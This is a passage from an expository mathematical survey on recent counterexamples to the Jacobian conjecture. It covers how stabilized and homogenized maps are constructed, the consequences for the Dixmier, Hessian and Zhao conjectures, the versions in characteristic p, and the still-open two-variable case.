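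| Map | Variables | Geometric degree | Degrees of the components | Jacobian determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F4 | 4 | 5 | 4, 11, 12, 21 | −44/9 |
| F5 | 4 | 10 | 3, 12, 14, 16 | 160/29 |
| F6 | 5 | 6 | 7, 38, 40, 42, 44 | −290 |
| F7 | 5 | 12 | 7, 86, 89, 92, 95 | 119377 |

The shape of the set of targets that F4 misses shows that F4 has no idle variable. The geometric degree alone cannot show this, because one of Gallagher's maps also has geometric degree 5.

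Let (v1, v2, v3, v4) be a target of F4 with v1 ≠ 0. Its preimages correspond to the simple roots of the quintic

w⁵ + w⁴ + αw³ + βw² + δw + β + 6,

where α = 4 + (9/2)v1v2, β = −6 − 9v1²v3 and δ = 9v1v2 + (9/2)v1v4. For the target (1, 0, 0, 0), for instance, the quintic is

w⁵ + w⁴ + 4w³ − 6w² = w²(w − 1)(w² + 2w + 6).

It has three simple roots, so this target has three preimages, one of which is (1, 0, 0, 0) itself. The double root at 0 does not give a preimage.

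F4 misses a target when its quintic has no simple root. The quintic is then either a fifth power or of the form (w − ρ)³(w − σ)². The only fifth power with the right w⁴ coefficient is (w + 1/5)⁵, and its constant term does not exceed its w² coefficient by 6, as it would have to. In the other case, the w⁴ coefficient gives σ = −(1 + 3ρ)/2, and the condition on the constant term becomes

3ρ⁵ + 2ρ⁴ + 2ρ³ − 2ρ² − ρ + 8 = 0.

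This equation has five different roots. Each root determines the three products v1v2, v1²v3 and v1v4 but leaves v1 free to take any nonzero value. Gao checks that F4 reaches every target with v1 = 0. So F4 misses exactly five curves, each a copy of the punctured line, the complex line with 0 removed.

A stabilized three-variable map cannot miss such a set. If the three-variable map misses a set M in C³, the stabilized map misses M times a line. If that product consists of curves, then M is a finite set of points and each missed curve is a copy of the whole line. A punctured line is not a copy of the whole line, because v1 is a nonconstant polynomial function on it that never vanishes, and the whole line has no such function. Changes of coordinates do not affect this argument, so F4 is not a stabilized three-variable map in any coordinates.

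The same reasoning applies to Alpöge's map F. The points F misses also form a punctured line, so F is not a stabilized two-variable map, even after a change of coordinates.

For F5 and F7, Gao looks at lost preimages instead of missed targets. He enlarges the input space by adding back the preimages that have escaped to infinity. For v1 ≠ 0, each target of F5 then has ten preimages, counted with multiplicity. All ten coincide only when

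v1v2 = 23/58, v1²v3 = 1709/9280 and v1³v4 = 1409/37120,

and these targets again form a punctured line. With an idle variable, the corresponding set would be a product with a line.

For F7, Gao uses the points where at least five of the twelve preimages coincide. This requires a solution to five polynomial equations in five unknowns. He first finds a solution modulo 7, (1, 3, 4, 5, 5), at which the Jacobian determinant of the five equations is not divisible by 7. By Hensel's lemma, a counterpart of Newton's method for arithmetic modulo powers of a prime, this solution extends to an exact one in algebraic numbers, which can be treated as complex numbers.

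F6, by contrast, has an idle variable. Its largest component has 904 terms, but Gao found explicit coordinate changes that reveal the variable. Removing it leaves a four-variable map Ψ of geometric degree 6 and determinant −54. The image of Ψ omits only a punctured line, so Ψ has no further idle variable. F4, F5 and Ψ are therefore four-variable counterexamples that do not come from three dimensions. Their geometric degrees are 5, 10 and 6, so no change of coordinates turns one into another.

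### Lowering the degree

Extra variables can also lower a map's degree. Suppose that one component f of a Keller map contains a product PQ. Add two variables v and w, with outputs v + P and w + Q, and then replace f by

f − (v + P)(w + Q) = (f − PQ) − vQ − wP − vw.

The product PQ is gone, and the new terms have lower degree if P and Q both have degree at least 2.

Neither step changes the determinant. The new variables extend the Jacobian matrix by a block with 1s on its diagonal and zeros above it, and subtracting the product of two outputs from a third is a map of the output space with determinant 1. Both steps also preserve collisions, because setting v = −P and w = −Q at each colliding point makes the two new outputs zero and leaves the value of f unchanged.

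The only term of degree 7 in F is x³y³z, in f1. With P = x²y² and Q = xyz, the new first component is

f1 − x³y³z − vxyz − wx²y² − vw.

The last three terms have degrees 4, 5 and 2, so the component now has degree 6, because of the term 3x²y⁴. The other components are f2, f3, v + x²y² and w + xyz, so the five-variable map has degree 6. It sends

(0, 0, −1/4, 0, 0), (1, −3/2, 13/2, −9/4, 39/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2, −9/4, 39/4)

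to (−1/4, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Two new variables are a high price for one term. In a paper dated October 2026, de Bondt (2026), in *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture*, saves variables by reusing factors, including a component that the map already has. In the coordinates of F, this component is f3. Since it ends in −x³z, the product y³f3 contains −x³y³z. Add one variable v with output v + y³, and then add (v + y³)f3 to f1. This removes both x³y³z and 3x²y⁴. In the same way, a variable w with output w + y² allows one to add 3(w + y²)f3 to f2, which removes 3x³y²z and 9x²y³. The result is the five-variable map with components

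z + 4y² + 3xyz + 9xy³ + 3x²y²z + v·f3

y + 3xz + 18xy² + 6x²yz + 3w·f3

f3, v + y³ and w + y².

Its degree is 5 and its determinant is still −2. The three colliding points now have v = −y³ and w = −y², so the second becomes (1, −3/2, 13/2, 27/8, −9/4).

Repeating such steps reduces any Keller map to degree 3. A term of degree 4 or more is a product of two factors of degree at least 2, so a step can replace it with terms of lower degree. The reduction stops at degree 3 because a term of that degree has a linear factor Q, so wP also has degree 3. No other method could reduce a counterexample to degree 2, because Wang's theorem rules out any of that degree.

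### Cubic maps and cubes of linear forms

Before 2026, mathematicians hoped to use this reduction to prove the conjecture. Yagzhev in 1980 and Bass, Connell and Wright in 1982 showed that it would suffice to treat maps of the form

v ↦ v + H(v),

where every nonzero component of H is homogeneous of degree 3, meaning that all its terms have degree exactly 3. Drużkowski showed in 1983 that one can even take every component of H to be the cube of a linear form. Both reductions require the conjecture for such maps in all dimensions at once. Read in reverse, they turn Alpöge's map into counterexamples of these special forms in some higher dimension.

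To make a cubic map homogeneous, start with a map v + H2 + H3 of determinant 1, where H2 and H3 are the quadratic and cubic parts. Add a variable τ that is its own output, and consider

v + τH2 + τ²H3.

For each nonzero τ, this is the original map with its inputs multiplied by τ and its outputs divided by τ, so the determinant is still 1. The terms of τH2 have degree 3, but the terms of τ²H3 have degree 5. For each component with a nonzero cubic part C, we add a variable w with output w + C and subtract τ²(w + C) from the component. This replaces τ²C with −τ²w, which has degree 3. Setting τ = 1 recovers the original map's collisions. The construction adds one variable for each component of degree 3, plus one for τ.

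This is why de Bondt tried to keep the number of cubic components small. His best cubic map has twelve variables and five components of degree 3, so its homogeneous version has 12 + 5 + 1 = 18 variables. A similar procedure homogenizes maps of higher degree.

| Highest degree | Variables | Degrees of the components | Variables for a homogeneous H of this degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 7, 6, 4 | 15 |
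| 6 | 4 | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 15 |
| 4 | 8 | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 12 | five of degree 3, seven of degree 2 | 18 |

All these maps have integer coefficients, and de Bondt published Maxima worksheets for checking them. He does not prove that the numbers of variables are the smallest possible. According to de Bondt, X. Long's direct application of the classical reduction in July needed 39 variables for a cubic map and 79 for a homogeneous one. De Bondt first reached 14 and 21, then learned that Roy van Rijn had reached 12 and 19, and improved the 19 to 18.

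For Drużkowski's form, one also has to write each cubic term as a combination of cubes. Two identities suffice:

6x²y = (x + y)³ − (x − y)³ − 2y³

6xyz = (x + y + z)³ − (x + y)³ − (x + z)³ − (y + z)³ + x³ + y³ + z³.

In de Bondt's construction, the final number of variables equals the number of different cubes. A shorter identity expresses xyz with four cubes, but the seven in the identity above are easier to reuse across terms. The 18-variable map required 104 different cubes at first. Grouping terms before expanding them reduced this to 94, and splitting two terms to reuse existing cubes reduced it to 90.

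The result is a counterexample in dimension 90 in which each output is one variable plus the cube of a linear form. In 1999, Engelbert Hubbers had turned Pinchuk's map of the real plane into a map of this form with 1,999 variables. De Bondt got the count down to 91 before reaching 90. As an April Fools' joke in 2006, van den Essen had announced a counterexample by de Bondt in dimension 91 in an email to prominent researchers in the field. He chose the number because 1 April was the 91st day of the year.

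### Other conjectures that fall

Some conjectures in other parts of mathematics imply the Jacobian conjecture, so they are false too. The best known is Jacques Dixmier's, from 1968, about the Weyl algebra, which consists of the differential operators in n variables with polynomial coefficients. It states that every map from this algebra to itself that respects sums, products and constants is invertible. Dixmier asked the question for n = 1. The conjecture for n variables implies the Jacobian conjecture in dimension n, so it is false for every n ≥ 3.

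For n = 3, F gives a counterexample directly. Because its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, the inverse of its Jacobian matrix has polynomial entries. These entries are the coefficients of three commuting first-order differential operators D1, D2 and D3, which act on f1, f2 and f3 as ∂/∂x, ∂/∂y and ∂/∂z act on x, y and z. Sending x, y, z to f1, f2, f3 and the three derivatives to D1, D2, D3 therefore preserves the defining relations of the Weyl algebra.

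This map is not invertible. In the Weyl algebra, the polynomials in x, y and z form a maximal commutative subalgebra. An invertible map would preserve this property, so the polynomials in f1, f2 and f3 would also form a maximal commutative subalgebra. But they form a strictly smaller subalgebra of the polynomials in x, y and z. They do not include x, because every polynomial in f1, f2 and f3 takes the same value at Alpöge's three points, and x does not. For n = 1 and n = 2, the construction has no starting point because no non-invertible Keller map is known.

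The Hessian conjecture is the Jacobian conjecture for gradient maps, whose components are the partial derivatives of a single polynomial. Guowu Meng proved that if it holds in 2n variables, then the Jacobian conjecture holds in n. To see how it fails, take the polynomial

v1f1 + v2f2 + v3f3

in the six variables x, y, z, v1, v2 and v3. Its derivatives with respect to v1, v2 and v3 are f1, f2 and f3, and its other derivatives vanish when the three new variables are zero. So the gradient map merges Alpöge's three points with zeros appended. Its Jacobian matrix contains the Jacobian matrix of F, its transpose and a block of zeros, which makes the determinant −(−2)² = −4. Meng and Liang Yang have since found a counterexample in five variables.

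Wenhua Zhao's vanishing conjecture states that if a polynomial P satisfies Δᵐ(Pᵐ) = 0 for all m ≥ 1, then Δᵐ(Pᵐ⁺¹) = 0 for all sufficiently large m. Here Δ is the Laplace operator, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each variable. The hypothesis means that the map v ↦ v − τ∇P, where ∇P is the gradient of P, has Jacobian determinant 1 for every number τ. Up to constant factors and derivatives, the polynomials Δᵐ(Pᵐ⁺¹) are the terms of a power series for the inverse of this map, so the conclusion means that the series is finite and the inverse is polynomial.

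Zhao proved that his conjecture for all numbers of variables is equivalent to the Jacobian conjecture in all dimensions. Since the Jacobian conjecture is false, Zhao's must have counterexamples too. De Bondt constructs explicit ones by doubling the number of variables in his maps, much as in the six-variable example above. The smallest of these has 28 variables and degree 8. Zhao had also reduced his conjecture to homogeneous polynomials of degree 4, and de Bondt's example of that kind has 36 variables.

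## Two variables and other number systems

Alpöge's map disproves the conjecture over the complex numbers for every number of variables from three up. Its coefficients are integers, so it also settles the conjecture for most other number systems. The main case it leaves open is two variables over the complex numbers.

### Integers, rational numbers and real numbers

The three points that F sends to the same point are rational, so the three-variable conjecture fails over every field of characteristic zero, including the real numbers, as Meng and Yang (2026) note in *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture*. Pinchuk's real map has a nonconstant determinant, so it left open whether the real conjecture holds when the determinant is constant. Migus points out that F is a counterexample to this version in three variables.

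The field does affect which targets F reaches. For instance, every preimage of (1/3, 4/3, 1) has x³ = 54/25. Since 54/25 is not the cube of a rational number, this target has no rational preimage.

Rescaling f1 is one way to make the determinant 1. Migus instead swaps f1 and f3 and halves f3, which gives the map

(x − (3/2)x²y − (1/2)x³z, f2, f1).

Its determinant is 1, and its first-degree part is simply (x, y, z).

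Fractions like these are not allowed over the integers, where a Keller map must have determinant 1 or −1. There is a way around this. If we replace y by 2y and z by 2z in F, every coefficient becomes even, and we can halve all three components. The resulting map F* has components

(1 + 2xy)³z + 4y²(1 + 2xy)(2 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + 2xy)²z + 12xy²(2 + 3xy)

x − 3x²y − x³z.

Its determinant is −2 · 4/8 = −1, and it sends the integer points (1, 0, 1) and (0, 3, −71) both to (1, 3, 0), so the conjecture is false over the integers too. Borisov, Gabber and Vasiu recall in *On endomorphisms of affine spaces and the Jacobian problem* that any complex counterexample leads to one over the integers, but with more variables. This integer counterexample needs only three variables.

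### Why characteristic p needs a different statement

The characteristic of a field is the number of 1s that one must add to get 0, or zero if this never happens. For a prime p, the simplest field of characteristic p consists of the remainders 0, 1, …, p − 1 with arithmetic modulo p.

Taken literally, the conjecture fails in characteristic p even for n = 1. The derivative of xᵖ there is pxᵖ⁻¹ = 0, so the polynomial x − xᵖ has derivative 1 and is a Keller map. But by Fermat's little theorem, xᵖ = x for every remainder modulo p, so the map sends all p remainders to 0 and has no inverse.

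To avoid such examples, Adjamagbo conjectured that over an algebraically closed field of characteristic p, a Keller map is an automorphism if its geometric degree is not a multiple of p. (In an algebraically closed field, every nonconstant polynomial has a root.) The map x − xᵖ has geometric degree p, so the conjecture does not apply to it. Borisov and colleagues note that if Adjamagbo's conjecture held for infinitely many primes, the original conjecture would follow. Since the original is false, Adjamagbo's can hold for at most finitely many primes, and explicit maps show that it holds for none.

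For p ≥ 5, F itself is a counterexample. Its Jacobian determinant, −2, is nonzero modulo p, and its geometric degree is still 3 because recovering the preimages from the associated cubic requires no division by primes other than 2.

For p = 3, F is still a Keller map that merges points, but its geometric degree is a multiple of p, so Adjamagbo's conjecture does not apply to it. Gao's map G, with determinant 2 and geometric degree 4, is a counterexample to the conjecture for p = 3. The only denominators in its formula are powers of 2, so G is defined modulo 3, and the equation for its preimages still has degree 4 modulo 3.

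### A separate map for characteristic 2

In characteristic 2 the determinant −2 is zero, so F is not a Keller map. The integer version F* has determinant −1, and modulo 2 it becomes

(z, y + xz, x + x²y + x³z).

This is a Keller map, but it does not refute Adjamagbo's conjecture. The third component equals x + x²(y + xz), so the preimages of a target (a, b, c) have z = a, y = b − ax and

x + bx² = c.

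This equation is quadratic, so the geometric degree has dropped from 3 to 2, a multiple of p, and one preimage has disappeared. Over the rational numbers, the third preimage of (1, 3, 0) under F* is (−1, 3/2, 11/2), which has no meaning modulo 2 because two of its coordinates have denominator 2.

Huq-Kuruvilla (2026), in *An explicit characteristic-2 counterexample to the separable Jacobian conjecture*, keeps all three preimages by returning to the product of a linear and a quadratic form. In Tao's notation, the two conditions on the coefficients combine to

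ℓ0²q2 − ℓ1 + 2ℓ1²q0 = 1.

Tao's coordinates for the solutions involve division by 2. In characteristic 2, however, the term 2ℓ1²q0 vanishes and signs do not matter, so the equation simply says that ℓ1 = 1 + ℓ0²q2. Put x = ℓ0 and z = q2. The other condition, ℓ0q1 + ℓ1q0 = 1, then makes q0 equal to 1 plus a multiple of x, say 1 + xy. After one slide in the output space, multiplication of the forms becomes the map

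(x + x²y, y + xz + x²yz, z + x²z²).

In characteristic 2, the map's Jacobian matrix has rows (1, x², 0), (z, 1 + x²z, x + x²y) and (0, 0, 1), so the determinant is 1 + x²z − x²z = 1. The map's geometric degree is 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

| Characteristic | Counterexample to Adjamagbo's version | Geometric degree | Points with the same image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Huq-Kuruvilla's map | 3 | (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) |
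| 3 | Gao's G | 4 | (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 2) |
| 5 or more | Alpöge's F | 3 | (1, 0, 2), (0, 6, −142) and (−1, 3, 11) |

All these maps have three variables. Borisov and colleagues left Adjamagbo's conjecture undecided, but in the September version of *On endomorphisms of affine spaces and the Jacobian problem*, Vasiu (2026) reports two-variable counterexamples for every prime p. For any whole numbers l ≥ 0 and m ≥ 1, there is also a two-variable Keller map in characteristic p that has geometric degree pm and misses exactly l points.

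These results do not decide the complex case. If one reads the coefficients of such a map as ordinary integers, its determinant is constant only modulo p. For example, x − xᵖ has the nonconstant derivative 1 − pxᵖ⁻¹ over the complex numbers.

### The two-variable case is still open

The conjecture is still open for two complex variables. Enrich Lucas and Planas-Vilanova wrote on 24 November 2026 that, to their knowledge, it was unsolved, and Mboya and colleagues treat it as a conjecture in a paper from the same month. Some papers do announce a proof. *Proof of Two Dimensional Jacobian Conjecture*, by Su in 2005, rests on a single lemma that Su calls the only nontrivial part. Specialists have continued to treat the problem as unsolved.

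Holding f3 at a nonzero value c does not turn F into a two-variable counterexample, because x is never zero on the surface f3 = c. Solving for z shows the shape of this surface:

z = (2x − 3x²y − c)/x³.

So x can be any nonzero number and y can be any number, and the surface is a copy of the plane with the line x = 0 removed.

The restricted map has a simple formula in the coordinates q = 1/x and r = y + 1/x. From K(r) = 0 and K′(r) = 2q, one gets

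(q, r) ↦ (a, b) = (qr + r² − cr³, 2q + 4r − 3cr²).

For c = 1, it sends (−3/2, 0), (2, −1) and (6, 3) to (0, −3). These are the three preimages of (0, −3, 1) from before, written in the new coordinates.

The formula makes sense on the whole (q, r)-plane, including the line q = 0, but its determinant is

r(4 − 6cr) − 2(q + 2r − 3cr²) = −2q.

The map folds along the line q = 0, so it is not a Keller map on the whole plane. The surface f3 = c is missing exactly this line, so the restricted map has no fold, but its domain is no longer C².

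A missing line makes a great difference. On the plane without the line q = 0, the map

(q, r) ↦ (q², r/(2q))

has determinant 1 and sends (q, r) and (−q, −r) to the same point. A counterexample on such a surface therefore says nothing about the conjecture on C².

When c = 0, the plane x = 0 is a copy of C², but F is one-to-one on it. The surface γ = 0 is again a plane with a line removed.

### Excluded geometric degrees

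Other slices of F also fail to give a two-variable counterexample. Suppose a surface in C³ is a copy of C² and F maps it into a plane. The restriction is invertible near every point, so it is a two-variable Keller map. Its geometric degree is at most 3 because no point has more than three preimages under F. Migus cites proofs that a two-variable Keller map cannot have geometric degree 2, 3 or 4, so the degree is 1 and F is one-to-one on the surface.

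The same argument applies to Gao's G and the other three-variable maps of geometric degree 4. A two-variable counterexample needs geometric degree at least 5. If it has real coefficients and misses an open region of the real plane, the degree must also be even, and so at least 6.

### Why the degrees must share a factor

The degrees of the polynomials are also restricted. Let P and Q be the components of a nonlinear Keller map in two variables, and let P⁺ and Q⁺ be their highest-degree parts. The Jacobian determinant of P⁺ and Q⁺ is the part of the full determinant in the highest possible degree. This part is zero because the full determinant is constant. In two variables, this implies that P⁺ and Q⁺ are constant multiples of Hᵐ and Hⁿ for some polynomial H, where m and n have no common factor.

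If m = 1, subtracting a multiple of Pⁿ from Q lowers the degree of Q without changing the determinant. If n = 1, the same works with P and Q exchanged. These steps preserve collisions, so if a counterexample exists, there is one in which neither degree divides the other. If one of the degrees in such a counterexample were prime, H would have to be linear, which Magnus's theorem on prime degrees rules out.

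With three variables, the highest-degree parts have more freedom. Those of F are x³y³z, 3x³y²z and −x³z, and their Jacobian determinant is also zero. They satisfy the relation

(3x³y²z)³ = −27(x³y³z)²(−x³z).

 

Both sides equal 27x⁹y⁶z³. The three parts are therefore related, but they are not powers of a single polynomial, so the two-variable argument does not apply to them.

### How large a counterexample would have to be

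In 1983, Tzuong-Tsieng Moh showed that a two-variable counterexample must have a component of degree above 100. According to *The two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture and the lower side of the Newton polygon* (2016), Moh found only four pairs of degrees below 100 that needed special treatment: 48 and 64, 50 and 75, 56 and 84, and 66 and 99. He excluded all four but published full details only for the first.

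*Increasing the degree of a possible counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Guccione, Guccione and colleagues, 2022) confirmed Moh's bound and raised it to 108 using Newton polygons. The Newton polygon of a polynomial is the smallest convex polygon that contains the origin and the point (i, j) for each term xⁱyʲ. In a minimal counterexample, the polygons of P and Q have the same shape but different sizes. The known restrictions leave only ten possible cases with degrees below 125.

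| Degrees of the components | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 48 and 64 | 1 | excluded by Moh in full |
| 50 and 75 | 2 | excluded by Moh without details, later in full |
| 56 and 84 | 1 | excluded by Moh without details, in full by Guccione and colleagues |
| 64 and 96 | 1 | excluded before 2022 |
| 66 and 99 | 1 | excluded by Moh without details, in full by Guccione and colleagues |
| 80 and 112 | 1 | excluded before 2022 |
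| 80 and 120 | 1 | excluded by Guccione and colleagues |
| 72 and 108 | 2 | one excluded by Guccione and colleagues, one open |

In the open case, changes of variables that allow negative powers of x reduce the degrees from 72 and 108 to 24 and 36 and make the determinant x². Guccione and colleagues could not solve the resulting system of equations for the coefficients. Excluding this case would raise the bound to 125. The work grows quickly beyond that, because *Some algorithms related to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2017) lists 34 possible shapes with degrees up to 150. *On the shape of possible counterexamples to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2014) acknowledges that excluding cases by brute force "gives no conceptual progress".

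The bound still shows that a two-variable counterexample would have a much higher degree than F, which has degree 7. Two general polynomials of degrees 72 and 108 have 8,696 coefficients, and requiring their Jacobian determinant to be constant imposes 16,109 conditions. This count doesn't rule out a counterexample, since symmetry made a similar count misleading for F, and no bound of this kind can prove the conjecture.

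### Other restrictions and a link to four variables

In *Some arithmetical aspects of the two dimensional Jacobian Conjecture*, Peretz (2026) proves that if a two-variable counterexample has integer coefficients and determinant 1, then any path of its asymptotic values contains only finitely many integer points. Asymptotic values are the limits of outputs along paths that run off to infinity. This finiteness fails in three variables, because under F preimages escape to infinity over the whole curve of targets (k², 4k, 0), which contains an integer point for every integer k.

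Vasiu's September paper also has a positive result in every dimension. It concerns Keller maps that first send n-dimensional space into (n + 1)-dimensional space and then drop a coordinate. If the first step has finite fibres and embeds the space as a hypersurface, apart from limited exceptions, the Keller map is an automorphism.

Adding any polynomial as an extra component puts a Keller map in this two-step form, so the extra component only has to take different values at points that the map sends to the same image. By the theorem, no polynomial does this for F. For example, x fails because (3, 2/3, −37/81) and (3, 8/3, −199/81) have the same image and the same x, and such pairs fill a surface. Likewise, no third polynomial can turn a two-variable counterexample into an embedding of the plane in C³.

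Meng proved that the two-variable Jacobian conjecture would also follow from the four-variable case of the Hessian conjecture, which concerns gradient maps. Meng and Yang list the known results.

| Number of variables | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | true | open | false | false | false |
| Hessian conjecture | true | true | true | open | false |

The five-variable counterexample comes from the six-variable polynomial v1f1 + v2f2 + v3f3. Because this polynomial is linear in z, z can be eliminated while keeping the determinant constant. The resulting polynomial is quadratic in v1, v2 and v3, so it has no linear variable left to eliminate, and the method cannot reach four variables.
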